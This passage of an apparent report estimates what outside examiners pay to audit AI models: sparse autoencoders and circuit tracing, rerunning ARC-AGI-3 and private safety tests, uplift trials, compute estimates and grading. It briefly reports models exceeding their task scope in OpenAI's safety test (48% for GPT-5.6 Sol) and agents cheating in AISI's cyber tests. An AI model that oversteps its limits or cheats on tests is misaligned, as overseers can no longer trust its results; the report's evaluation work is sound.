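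Storing those 33 terabytes costs about $760 a month at Amazon's 2025 list price of $23 per terabyte per month for standard storage. If H100s run at 30% of their peak speed during training, an autoencoder with 65,536 features costs $46 to train, and one with a million features costs about $700. Training the autoencoder becomes more expensive than running the model once the autoencoder has about 2 million features. This threshold is higher than the 744,000 features calculated from FLOP alone because Goodfire's chips ran Kimi K2 at only about 11% of their peak speed, compared with the 30% assumed for training.

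Saving activations from every layer adds little to the cost of running the model, which computes all its layers anyway, but it requires 61 times as much storage as saving one layer. Storing all the activations for a billion tokens costs about $20,000 a month, while recomputing them costs $470 to $1,100, so keeping them for more than a day or two wastes money unless the examiner keeps reusing them. The examiner can instead train the autoencoder on activations as the model produces them and then discard them, but every new autoencoder setting then requires running the large model again.

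### Circuit tracing

An SAE shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps from the prompt to the answer. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a block of the model does to its input. Researchers replace the blocks with transcoders and hold fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens. The direct connections between features then become linear, so software can calculate how much each feature contributed to the next and to the final word. The software graphs these connections and removes those that contribute little.

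The best graphs come from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to every later layer. Kimi K2's 61 layers have 61 × 62 ÷ 2 = 1,891 connections from a layer to itself or a later one, and each feature needs separate decoder weights for every connection from its layer. With 262,144 features per layer, the encoder and decoder together have about 3.7 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K2. Training them on 3 billion tokens would take 61,000 H100-hours, or about $180,000, and at 16 bytes per parameter would fill the memory of 734 chips. McDougall and colleagues used software that makes compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. This would reduce the cost, but all the parameters would still have to fit in memory.

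Google trained transcoders of this kind only for models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Anthropic published the method in 2025 with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and said it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Understanding one circuit took a person a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At that rate, one person would need more than a year to analyze 1,000 answers.

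These estimates are for a model with Kimi K2's dimensions and assume H100s at November prices and one month of storage. The autoencoder rows also assume Goodfire's 3 billion tokens and compression rate.

| Work | Largest expense | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three probes on 371 conversations | running the model | $3.50 |
| Steering with ten control vectors | writing new text | $360 |
| SAE, one layer, 65,536 features | running the model | $2,200 |
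| SAE, one layer, 34 million features | training | $26,000 |
| SAEs, all 61 layers, 65,536 features each | storage | $50,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 262,144 features per layer | training | $180,000 |

These prices cover one successful attempt and exclude salaries. A team doing this for the first time should expect to pay for several attempts.

### What researchers have trained so far

Anthropic showed in May 2024 that SAEs work on a large commercial model. It trained three on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. About 65% of the largest SAE's features were dead, meaning they never became active. Anthropic estimated that finding every feature this way would take far more compute than it took to train Claude.

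Google DeepMind studied smaller models but covered every layer. Its first Gemma Scope release, also from 2024, contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. DeepMind trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 did. On H100s running at 30% of peak speed, that compute would now cost roughly $170,000, and storing the activations would cost about $520,000 a month at Amazon's price.

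The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Storing that much data would cost $2.5 million a month at Amazon's price, so few outside groups could repeat the project in the same way. Google released the results publicly, so an examiner studying Gemma 3 can use them at very little cost. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and reports that open autoencoders are still scarce because training them is expensive.

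Published work on models near the frontier covers single layers. Goodfire released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Some of their features correspond to typical reasoning behavior, such as backtracking after a mistake. With an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire could change both the model's reasoning and its answer by turning features up or down while it reasoned. These projects show that a small company can do this kind of work on a trillion-parameter model. They are much less thorough than Gemma Scope 2, because they miss anything the model represents only in one of the other 60 layers.

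### Getting activations out of a large model

The free programs that run large models efficiently, such as vLLM and SGLang, normally return text and discard the activations. Standard research software exposes the activations but is slow. AISI's add-on for vLLM also exposes them, and on a 30-billion-parameter model it was 8 times faster than one common research library and 45 times faster than another. Reading activations slowed vLLM by only about 20%. AISI ran the comparison on the cluster it had optimized the tool for, so others may see a smaller advantage.

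Much of the work in building such a tool is tracking which token each activation belongs to. Serving software keeps the chips busy by joining tokens from many conversations into one long row and cutting long documents into pieces. Goodfire, which modified SGLang for its project, had to record where every token came from to put the activations back in order. A mistake in this step attaches activations to the wrong words without stopping the program, so the examiner may notice only that the probe works badly.

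Moving the data is also a problem, because at 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces 200 megabytes of activations per second on each machine, and all 61 would produce 12 gigabytes. Goodfire copied the activations into a spare area of the chip's memory, then to the main processor and then to disk, so that disk writes never delayed the model. It also saved a great deal of time by recording activations while the model processed existing text, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but generates new ones one at a time.

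A model this large is split over many chips, each of which computes only part of every layer, so copying the data on one chip may give an incomplete activation. Goodfire and AISI avoid this by reading the residual stream after the chips have combined their results. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another tool, for models of up to 70 billion parameters, that reads and steers every layer while the model runs normally.

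Reading the residual stream also avoids most of the difficulty with mixtures of experts, because the stream holds the combined output of whichever experts the router chose. Circuit tracing can't avoid this difficulty, because its transcoders have to imitate the calculations inside each layer. In an ordinary model, a transcoder imitates one block of calculations per layer, but in Kimi K2 it would have to imitate a router and 384 experts, of which eight process any given token. Steering can also send tokens to different experts, so it may change the model's behavior partly by changing which experts process them.

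*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents free software that reads and alters activations at 34 points in a model, whereas standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large recent model, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as the usual research library. Lin checked its output on more than 50 models and found several errors in other tools while doing so, so it's worth comparing two tools on a small sample before relying on either.

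### The National Deep Inference Fabric

American researchers can avoid most of this work by using the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared facility that hosts large open-weight models and lets many people experiment on them at once for free. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it.

A user writes an experiment with NNsight, NDIF's free software, which converts it into a list of operations to run at particular points in the model. The user's computer sends this list to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model's normal calculations and returns only the results the user asked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain that this lets several experiments share one loaded copy of the model. On an ordinary university cluster, each team would have to load its own.

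The hardware required is modest. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four older A40s each, all part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Renting eight H200s at the November price would cost $55 an hour, or about $482,000 a year. The largest model NDIF offers is DeepSeek R1, followed by Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. NDIF labels these two "warm" and its smaller Llama models "hot", which suggests it loads the two largest only when someone requests them.

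NCSA's *Delta* gives 141 gigabytes of memory per H200, so the large machine has 1,128 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would fit, but Kimi K3, at 1,561 gigabytes, would not. R1, released in January 2025, is far behind the current frontier. NDIF is therefore well suited to developing methods but less useful for examining a model in the weeks after its release. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users also need a US affiliation or collaborator, although anyone can run NNsight on their own machines. *eDIF* (2025) is a feasibility study for a European counterpart.

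Shared facilities address the gap between the models researchers study and the more capable open models available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Much better open models already existed, and the paper attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of running them.

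### Are feature dictionaries worth the money?

SAEs have often done worse than simple probes on tasks where both can be used. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing both for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on types of prompt it hadn't seen in training, while probes that used SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar types. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, another 2025 study, compared the two approaches on 113 classification datasets, including cases with scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled data that might have favored SAEs. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

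These results considerably weaken the case for using SAEs as detectors. An SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the lost information may be what the detector needs. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation and requires about a thousandth of the resources. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team has lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although it still considered the new collection worth releasing.

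Examiners also can't easily tell whether an SAE is any good. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of quality. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a study titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If features from a network with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from a trained network, a high score doesn't show that the examiner has learned anything about the model.

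The case for SAEs is that they can reveal behaviors nobody has thought of, which an examiner can't train a probe to detect. In both of those comparisons, the researchers already knew what to look for. Goodfire wasn't looking for R1's tendency to treat the opening words of its own reasoning as part of the prompt, but the features changed sharply at that point, which helped explain why steering had failed. Anthropic's autoencoders learned features for deception without being given examples of it.

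An SAE can still miss things the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. An SAE could also miss a dangerous tendency that rarely shows up in the training text, so failing to find a feature for it is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

Most outside examiners should begin with probes for the behaviors they already worry about, and train an SAE only if something in the transcripts remains unexplained. If the SAE has a suspicious feature, they can form a hypothesis from it and test that on new examples with a probe, which takes little compute. They should also check whether someone has already trained an SAE for the model. Goodfire published its R1 autoencoders with databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which researchers can search without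 GPUs.

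## Which developer claims can an outsider reproduce, and at what cost?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's launch in September 2026, reported that the model scored 99.9% on the public benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and never went beyond the limits of its task in OpenAI's own new safety test. An outsider can rerun something very close to the benchmark test for about $20,000, but can't rerun the safety test at any price without OpenAI's tasks.

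Developers make several other kinds of claims, and the cost of checking them ranges from a few hours' work to nearly $200 million.

| Claim | What a check needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | paid access and the same scaffold | $14,000–$21,000 for ARC-AGI-3 |
| Result of a private test | the developer's tasks, or a substitute test | $6,000–$19,000 for a substitute |
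| Human uplift | participants, experts, often a laboratory | $400,000 or more |
| Compute used in training | model size and training tokens, or hardware records | mostly staff time |
| Effect of a training method | training small models | $40,000 per model |
| Result of a full training run | training the model again | $174 million |

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored squares and a list of legal moves, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

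*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% on the benchmark with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The two scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon also differ, at 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard scaffold, at 81.2%.

The two scaffolds differ in what they keep between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the transcript when it gets long.

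OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained. The official scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026). The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both scores.

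Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard scaffold tests models under the same minimal conditions. The adapter measures what a customer can get from the model by using its developer's own features, which is closer to what a safety examiner wants to know. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the comparison most people repeated in September did this, setting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold, which is still eight times Sol's score.

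### What an outsider needs for a rerun

The scaffold is the most important detail for reproducing a score, and "the official scaffold" isn't precise enough because the prompt may have changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that ARC Prize rewrote the original prompt because it led GPT and Gemini models to reply with only a move and no visible reasoning. An outsider using the old prompt would get a different score from the same model.

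The outsider also needs to know which games the developer used. ARC Prize publishes 25 games and keeps a semi-private set for its own tests. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so an outsider who used the public games to check a semi-private score could get a higher result even if the original claim was correct.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Zeng and colleagues scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test its predictions. They ran every game that scored below 80 a second time at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, so anyone who runs each game once should expect less. The same model has now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same games. ARC Prize hasn't verified the 95.35% result.

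Failures unrelated to the model's ability can also affect a reproduced score. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't finish an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at its highest effort setting because its connection kept timing out, and ARC Prize left that score out. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, when other models produced incomplete output, ARC Prize marked the remaining tasks as incorrect. An outsider whose rerun has a few timeouts could get a score several points lower or no score at all, depending on which rule they follow.

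Grading is easy here because the software counts the moves. If a language model does the grading, the outsider needs to know which model was used and what instructions it had. They also need the token budget, or at least the rule for what happens when the transcript gets too long. That rule was one of the two settings that together nearly tripled Sol's score.

### What the rerun costs

The most complete published cost figures are for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's score and cost on the semi-private games at six effort settings, with costs in September 2026 prices.

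| Effort setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

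The cheapest run here with either scaffold was the one at maximum effort, although lower effort settings usually save money. A model that reasons less about each move probably makes more moves, and each one adds the cost of rereading its notes. On the standard scaffold, turning off reasoning would have cost an outsider nearly twice as much and produced a much worse score.

The adapter scores hardly depend on effort, and the best one came from the third-highest setting, which looks like chance variation between runs. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement is the highest of six results, the lowest of which is 96.7%, so an outsider who got 98% would have reproduced it for practical purposes. All 12 runs together cost $358,503, but checking one claim doesn't require repeating all of them.

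GPT-6.2 Astra should be cheaper to test, because DoNews' *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* reports that OpenAI cut the price per token by 20%. If the new model used as many tokens as the old one did at maximum effort, a run would cost $17,332 × 0.8 = $13,866 with the adapter and $26,098 × 0.8 = $20,878 with the standard scaffold. Checking both scores would cost about $35,000 at November prices. The total may be lower, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

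Switching scaffolds can greatly change the cost without changing the score. The Strands Agents scaffold keeps the game history in an external log and looks up only the relevant parts. Strands Agents cites research in which this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two other approaches with similar scores.

The human side of the comparison costs more to reproduce than the model's. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. It paid $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. If each person came once, the sessions cost about $57,500, and bonuses for up to nine games each could have added as much as $22,500. Few outsiders would repeat this, but the claim that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels depends on the human baseline as much as on the model's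 results.

### Private tests in system cards

Developers report their safety tests for a new model in a system card. Judging by the contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the GPT-6.2 system card covers biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the model, but to reproduce many of the other results, an outsider would need tasks that the developer keeps private. There are sometimes good reasons for keeping them private, because published questions can end up in training data and questions about weapons can be dangerous.

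In a safety test reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs next to the result, and 0% means little without it. By a rule of thumb for rare behavior, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs with no violations, or 0.3% after 1,000.

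An outsider can write new impossible tasks and see whether Astra stays within bounds. At the $6.24 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for the model in October, 1,000 runs would cost $6,240 and 3,000 would cost about $18,700. These runs would test the claim people care about, that the model respects limits, but they couldn't check the 0% figure, because if Astra overstepped in 5% of the new tasks, OpenAI could fairly answer that the tasks were different.

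Some developers have let outsiders review a private test instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to assess its adversarial fine-tuning. They saw unpublished details of the data and methods, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. This kind of review takes little beyond the reviewers' time, and it can find design flaws that an exact rerun would repeat. But the reviewers didn't train the model themselves, so they had to trust the reported scores. ARC Prize's semi-private games avoid this problem because an outside body owns the tasks and runs the model itself.

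System cards also contain conclusions, such as that a model is below the developer's threshold for serious danger. An outsider can check such a conclusion only if the threshold is measurable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often defined the limits of acceptable risk with words like "severe", and wrote that they "may consider" steps as important as pausing development. An outsider cannot tell whether a company has kept such a promise by rerunning its tests. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

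### Human uplift

Human uplift is how much better people can do something dangerous with a model than without it. A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure this, because a person using the model may not know what to ask, or may fail in the lab even after getting a good answer. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomized trial in which one group has the model and the internet and the other has only the internet.

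Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. The group without the model averaged 25%, and the group using Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. Repeating the trial wouldn't cost much by the standards of this field. Paying twenty participants $50 an hour for 16 hours each would cost $16,000, plus the graders' pay. The obstacle is that an ordinary customer can't get the model without its safeguards.

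*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an independent group's laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the uplift at a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

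The percentages in the main result correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By the formula for comparing two success rates, groups of that size can reliably detect an increase from 6.6% only if it reaches about 22%, more than triple the starting rate. Detecting a doubling would take about 317 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

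Such trials are expensive because of the labour and laboratories they require. If each of the 153 participants worked 100 hours at $25 an hour, their pay would total $382,500, before laboratory space, materials and supervisors. On the same assumptions, pay for a trial large enough to detect a doubling would be about $1.6 million. It would also take months to recruit for and run, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. For most claims about uplift, an outsider can realistically check the trial's design and statistics but not repeat it.

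### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training claims are about the past, so testing the finished model gives only indirect evidence. Compute is the easiest to check, because there are two ways to calculate it and they should agree:

*training compute = 6 FLOP × active parameters × training tokens*

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved*

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to try both. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for that stage, or 9.6 billion seconds. That works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, about a third of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision. This rate is normal for a large training run, so the claim is plausible. Had DeepSeek reported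 a tenth of the hours, the implied rate would have been more than three times that peak, and an outsider with a calculator could have shown that something was wrong.

The same report priced the whole run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this for the cost of creating the model, but DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Checking this claim therefore mostly means reading what the figure covers.

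Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how many tokens it was trained on. They can guess its size from its speed and price, or infer its training compute from its scores by estimating how much compute an older model would have needed to match them. If the guesses for parameters and tokens could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the compute estimate could be anywhere from a quarter to four times the true value. Estimates based on scores are systematically too high when a developer trains more efficiently than the developers of older models did, so a threefold gain in efficiency makes the estimate three times too high.

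Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He credits better algorithms for most of the recent progress. Outsiders can't confirm these claims without the company's records, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer because California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. But one would expect public estimates to be too high if outsiders underestimated the gains in efficiency.

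Estimates of spending contain these errors and others. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 to hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates spread the price of the hardware over its life and add the cost of energy. Poleg warns that they are very uncertain, and the chart probably overstates the cost because each point is the highest estimate so far. If Epoch AI overestimated the cost of one model, the line would stay too high until a more expensive model came along.

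Claims that a developer left certain data out of training are even harder to check. An outsider can ask the model about the excluded subject, but a wrong answer may mean that the material was not in the training data, that the model is refusing, or that later training suppressed the knowledge. A right answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may have inferred it from permitted sources. An outsider with access to the weights can fine-tune the model to help separate these cases, since suppressed knowledge tends to come back quickly. If the weights are closed, someone has to look at the developer's records.

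### Retraining

The most direct way to check a training claim is to train the model again. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the sum is:

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million GPU-hours*

The training run would cost $174 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or $205 million at the late-November H100 price of $2.95. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. These figures assume that everything works the first time, and they leave out data, staff and the reinforcement learning that follows.

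Even an outsider with $174 million couldn't reproduce the model, because they would lack the developer's data and code, and small differences in either would produce a different model. If the outsider's model performed worse, nobody could tell whether the developer had exaggerated or the outsider had made a mistake.

Smaller runs are far cheaper, because the cost is proportional to the compute:

| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour |
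|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $40,000 |
| DeepSeek V3's main training stage | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $5.7 million |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $17 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $174 million |

The first row is for models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and AISI. The study tested a claim that matters for open-weight releases, that a model trained without dangerous biological material is hard to make dangerous afterward. The researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded subject and did no worse on unrelated tests, but they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Training one filtered model and one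 unfiltered model for comparison would cost about $80,000.

Small replications like this one can test whether a method works. They can also test claims about efficiency, such as a new optimizer needing half the compute. An outsider can train pairs of models at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, with and without the new method, and see whether the advantage holds as the models grow. One series of three models costs about $19,000, and both series cost about $39,000. The largest run would still use 10,000 times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and some advantages shrink or disappear at larger scales.

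Experiments on small models can't test claims about abilities that only large models have. A model with 6.9 billion parameters won't carry out a long hacking task, however its developer trained it. These experiments also can't show that a particular company did what it described. *Deep Ignorance* makes it more believable that filtering protects a model like gpt-oss, but an outsider would need to examine OpenAI's data to check whether its filter caught the right documents.

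## What staff, software and secure facilities does the work need?

The computing costs given so far exclude the work of writing the tasks, building a safe place to run them and reading the results. This work costs little for a plain question-and-answer test, because public questions and free software cover most of it. For agent tests, labor can easily cost more than tokens.

Specialists first write the tasks, and skilled people attempt them to gauge how hard they are. Engineers then build the environments the agents will work in and adapt the scaffold to the new model. After the runs, someone has to check the transcripts for cheating and broken tasks before the team can write its report.

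### Writing tasks and timing people

By November 2024, a year after its founding, AISI had spent thousands of hours building its test suites. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, a job advertisement for someone to design office tasks and write grading rubrics, lists a salary of $115,000 to $200,000. At that salary and 2,080 working hours a year, each thousand hours of task writing costs about $55,000 to $96,000 before overheads.

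Some testers buy expertise from outside companies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialist data companies. Few examiners could employ experts in that many fields, but they still need to check the tasks they buy, because other people's benchmarks can be flawed. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI reviewed eight such benchmarks in an October batch. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

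METR's time horizons also require a human time for each task. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To determine *h*, METR needs tasks much longer than *h* that the model mostly fails. In early 2026 its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put this model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours.

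The remedy is longer tasks, which are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and at that rate the cost grows as follows:

| Length of task | One attempt | 20 tasks, three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $400 | $24,000 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | $480,000 |

These are minimum figures. If people finish only half their attempts, each usable completion time costs up to twice as much. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for the longest tasks at any price, because they would have to leave their jobs for weeks.

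People may also be unwilling to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of how much AI speeds up software developers, in which some developers declined to take part or withheld certain work because they expected AI to make that work faster. Developers who agree to work without AI for a month may be unusual, which would make their times a poor baseline.

The same report says that most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, and that even the expanded set was nearly saturated. In November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks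 are more open-ended and that METR estimates they would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating how long a task takes is much cheaper than paying someone to work on it for a month. But if the estimates are 50% too high, the horizon will be too long by about as much, and running the model more times won't reveal the error.

### Grading by hand

Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a research plan is good. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic and planning a study. Each model got one attempt, its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. Epoch AI then judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this kind of test takes more work than most benchmarks.

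Testing six models on 11 tasks produces 66 pieces of work to grade. If an expert needs two hours for each, grading takes 132 hours and costs $7,300 to $12,700 at the salaries Epoch AI advertises. This is affordable, but hand grading doesn't scale to the number of runs needed to support a claim about rare behavior. At two hours each, 3,000 runs would take 6,000 hours, or nearly three working years, and cost $330,000 to $580,000.

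Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and the results suggest that expert judgment is worth paying for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. An examiner who looked only at the index would know which models lead, but not that their work still falls short of an employee's.

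### Software that outsiders can reuse

Much of the basic software is free. AISI released Inspect, its testing program, in 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tools, long conversations and grading by other models, and AISI has since published dozens of ready-made tests for it. A toolkit for running agents in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) followed in 2025, and in June 2026 AISI released parts of its wider research software as an Engineering Playbook. A university group can now run a public agent benchmark without writing its own testing program.

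For every new model, someone still has to check that the model's tool requests work in the scaffold, that the scaffold keeps whatever reasoning the model needs, and that the time and token limits suit it. Agent tests also depend on many separate pieces of software, and AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that this creates many opportunities for bugs.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) shows how a time limit can distort a comparison between models. GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard, with the same scaffold. Transluce reran the test, found a gap of 11.4 points, and used its transcript tool, Docent, to compare the failures. It found the cause in less than an hour. The newer model had run out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for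 the older one, and the prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model did 7 points better. That comparison probably excludes many of the slowest tasks, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex is better overall, but the leaderboard score was clearly a poor measure of what the model could do.

### Reading the transcripts

Someone has to read transcripts because agents cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent broke into a system or found the answer left in the test environment.

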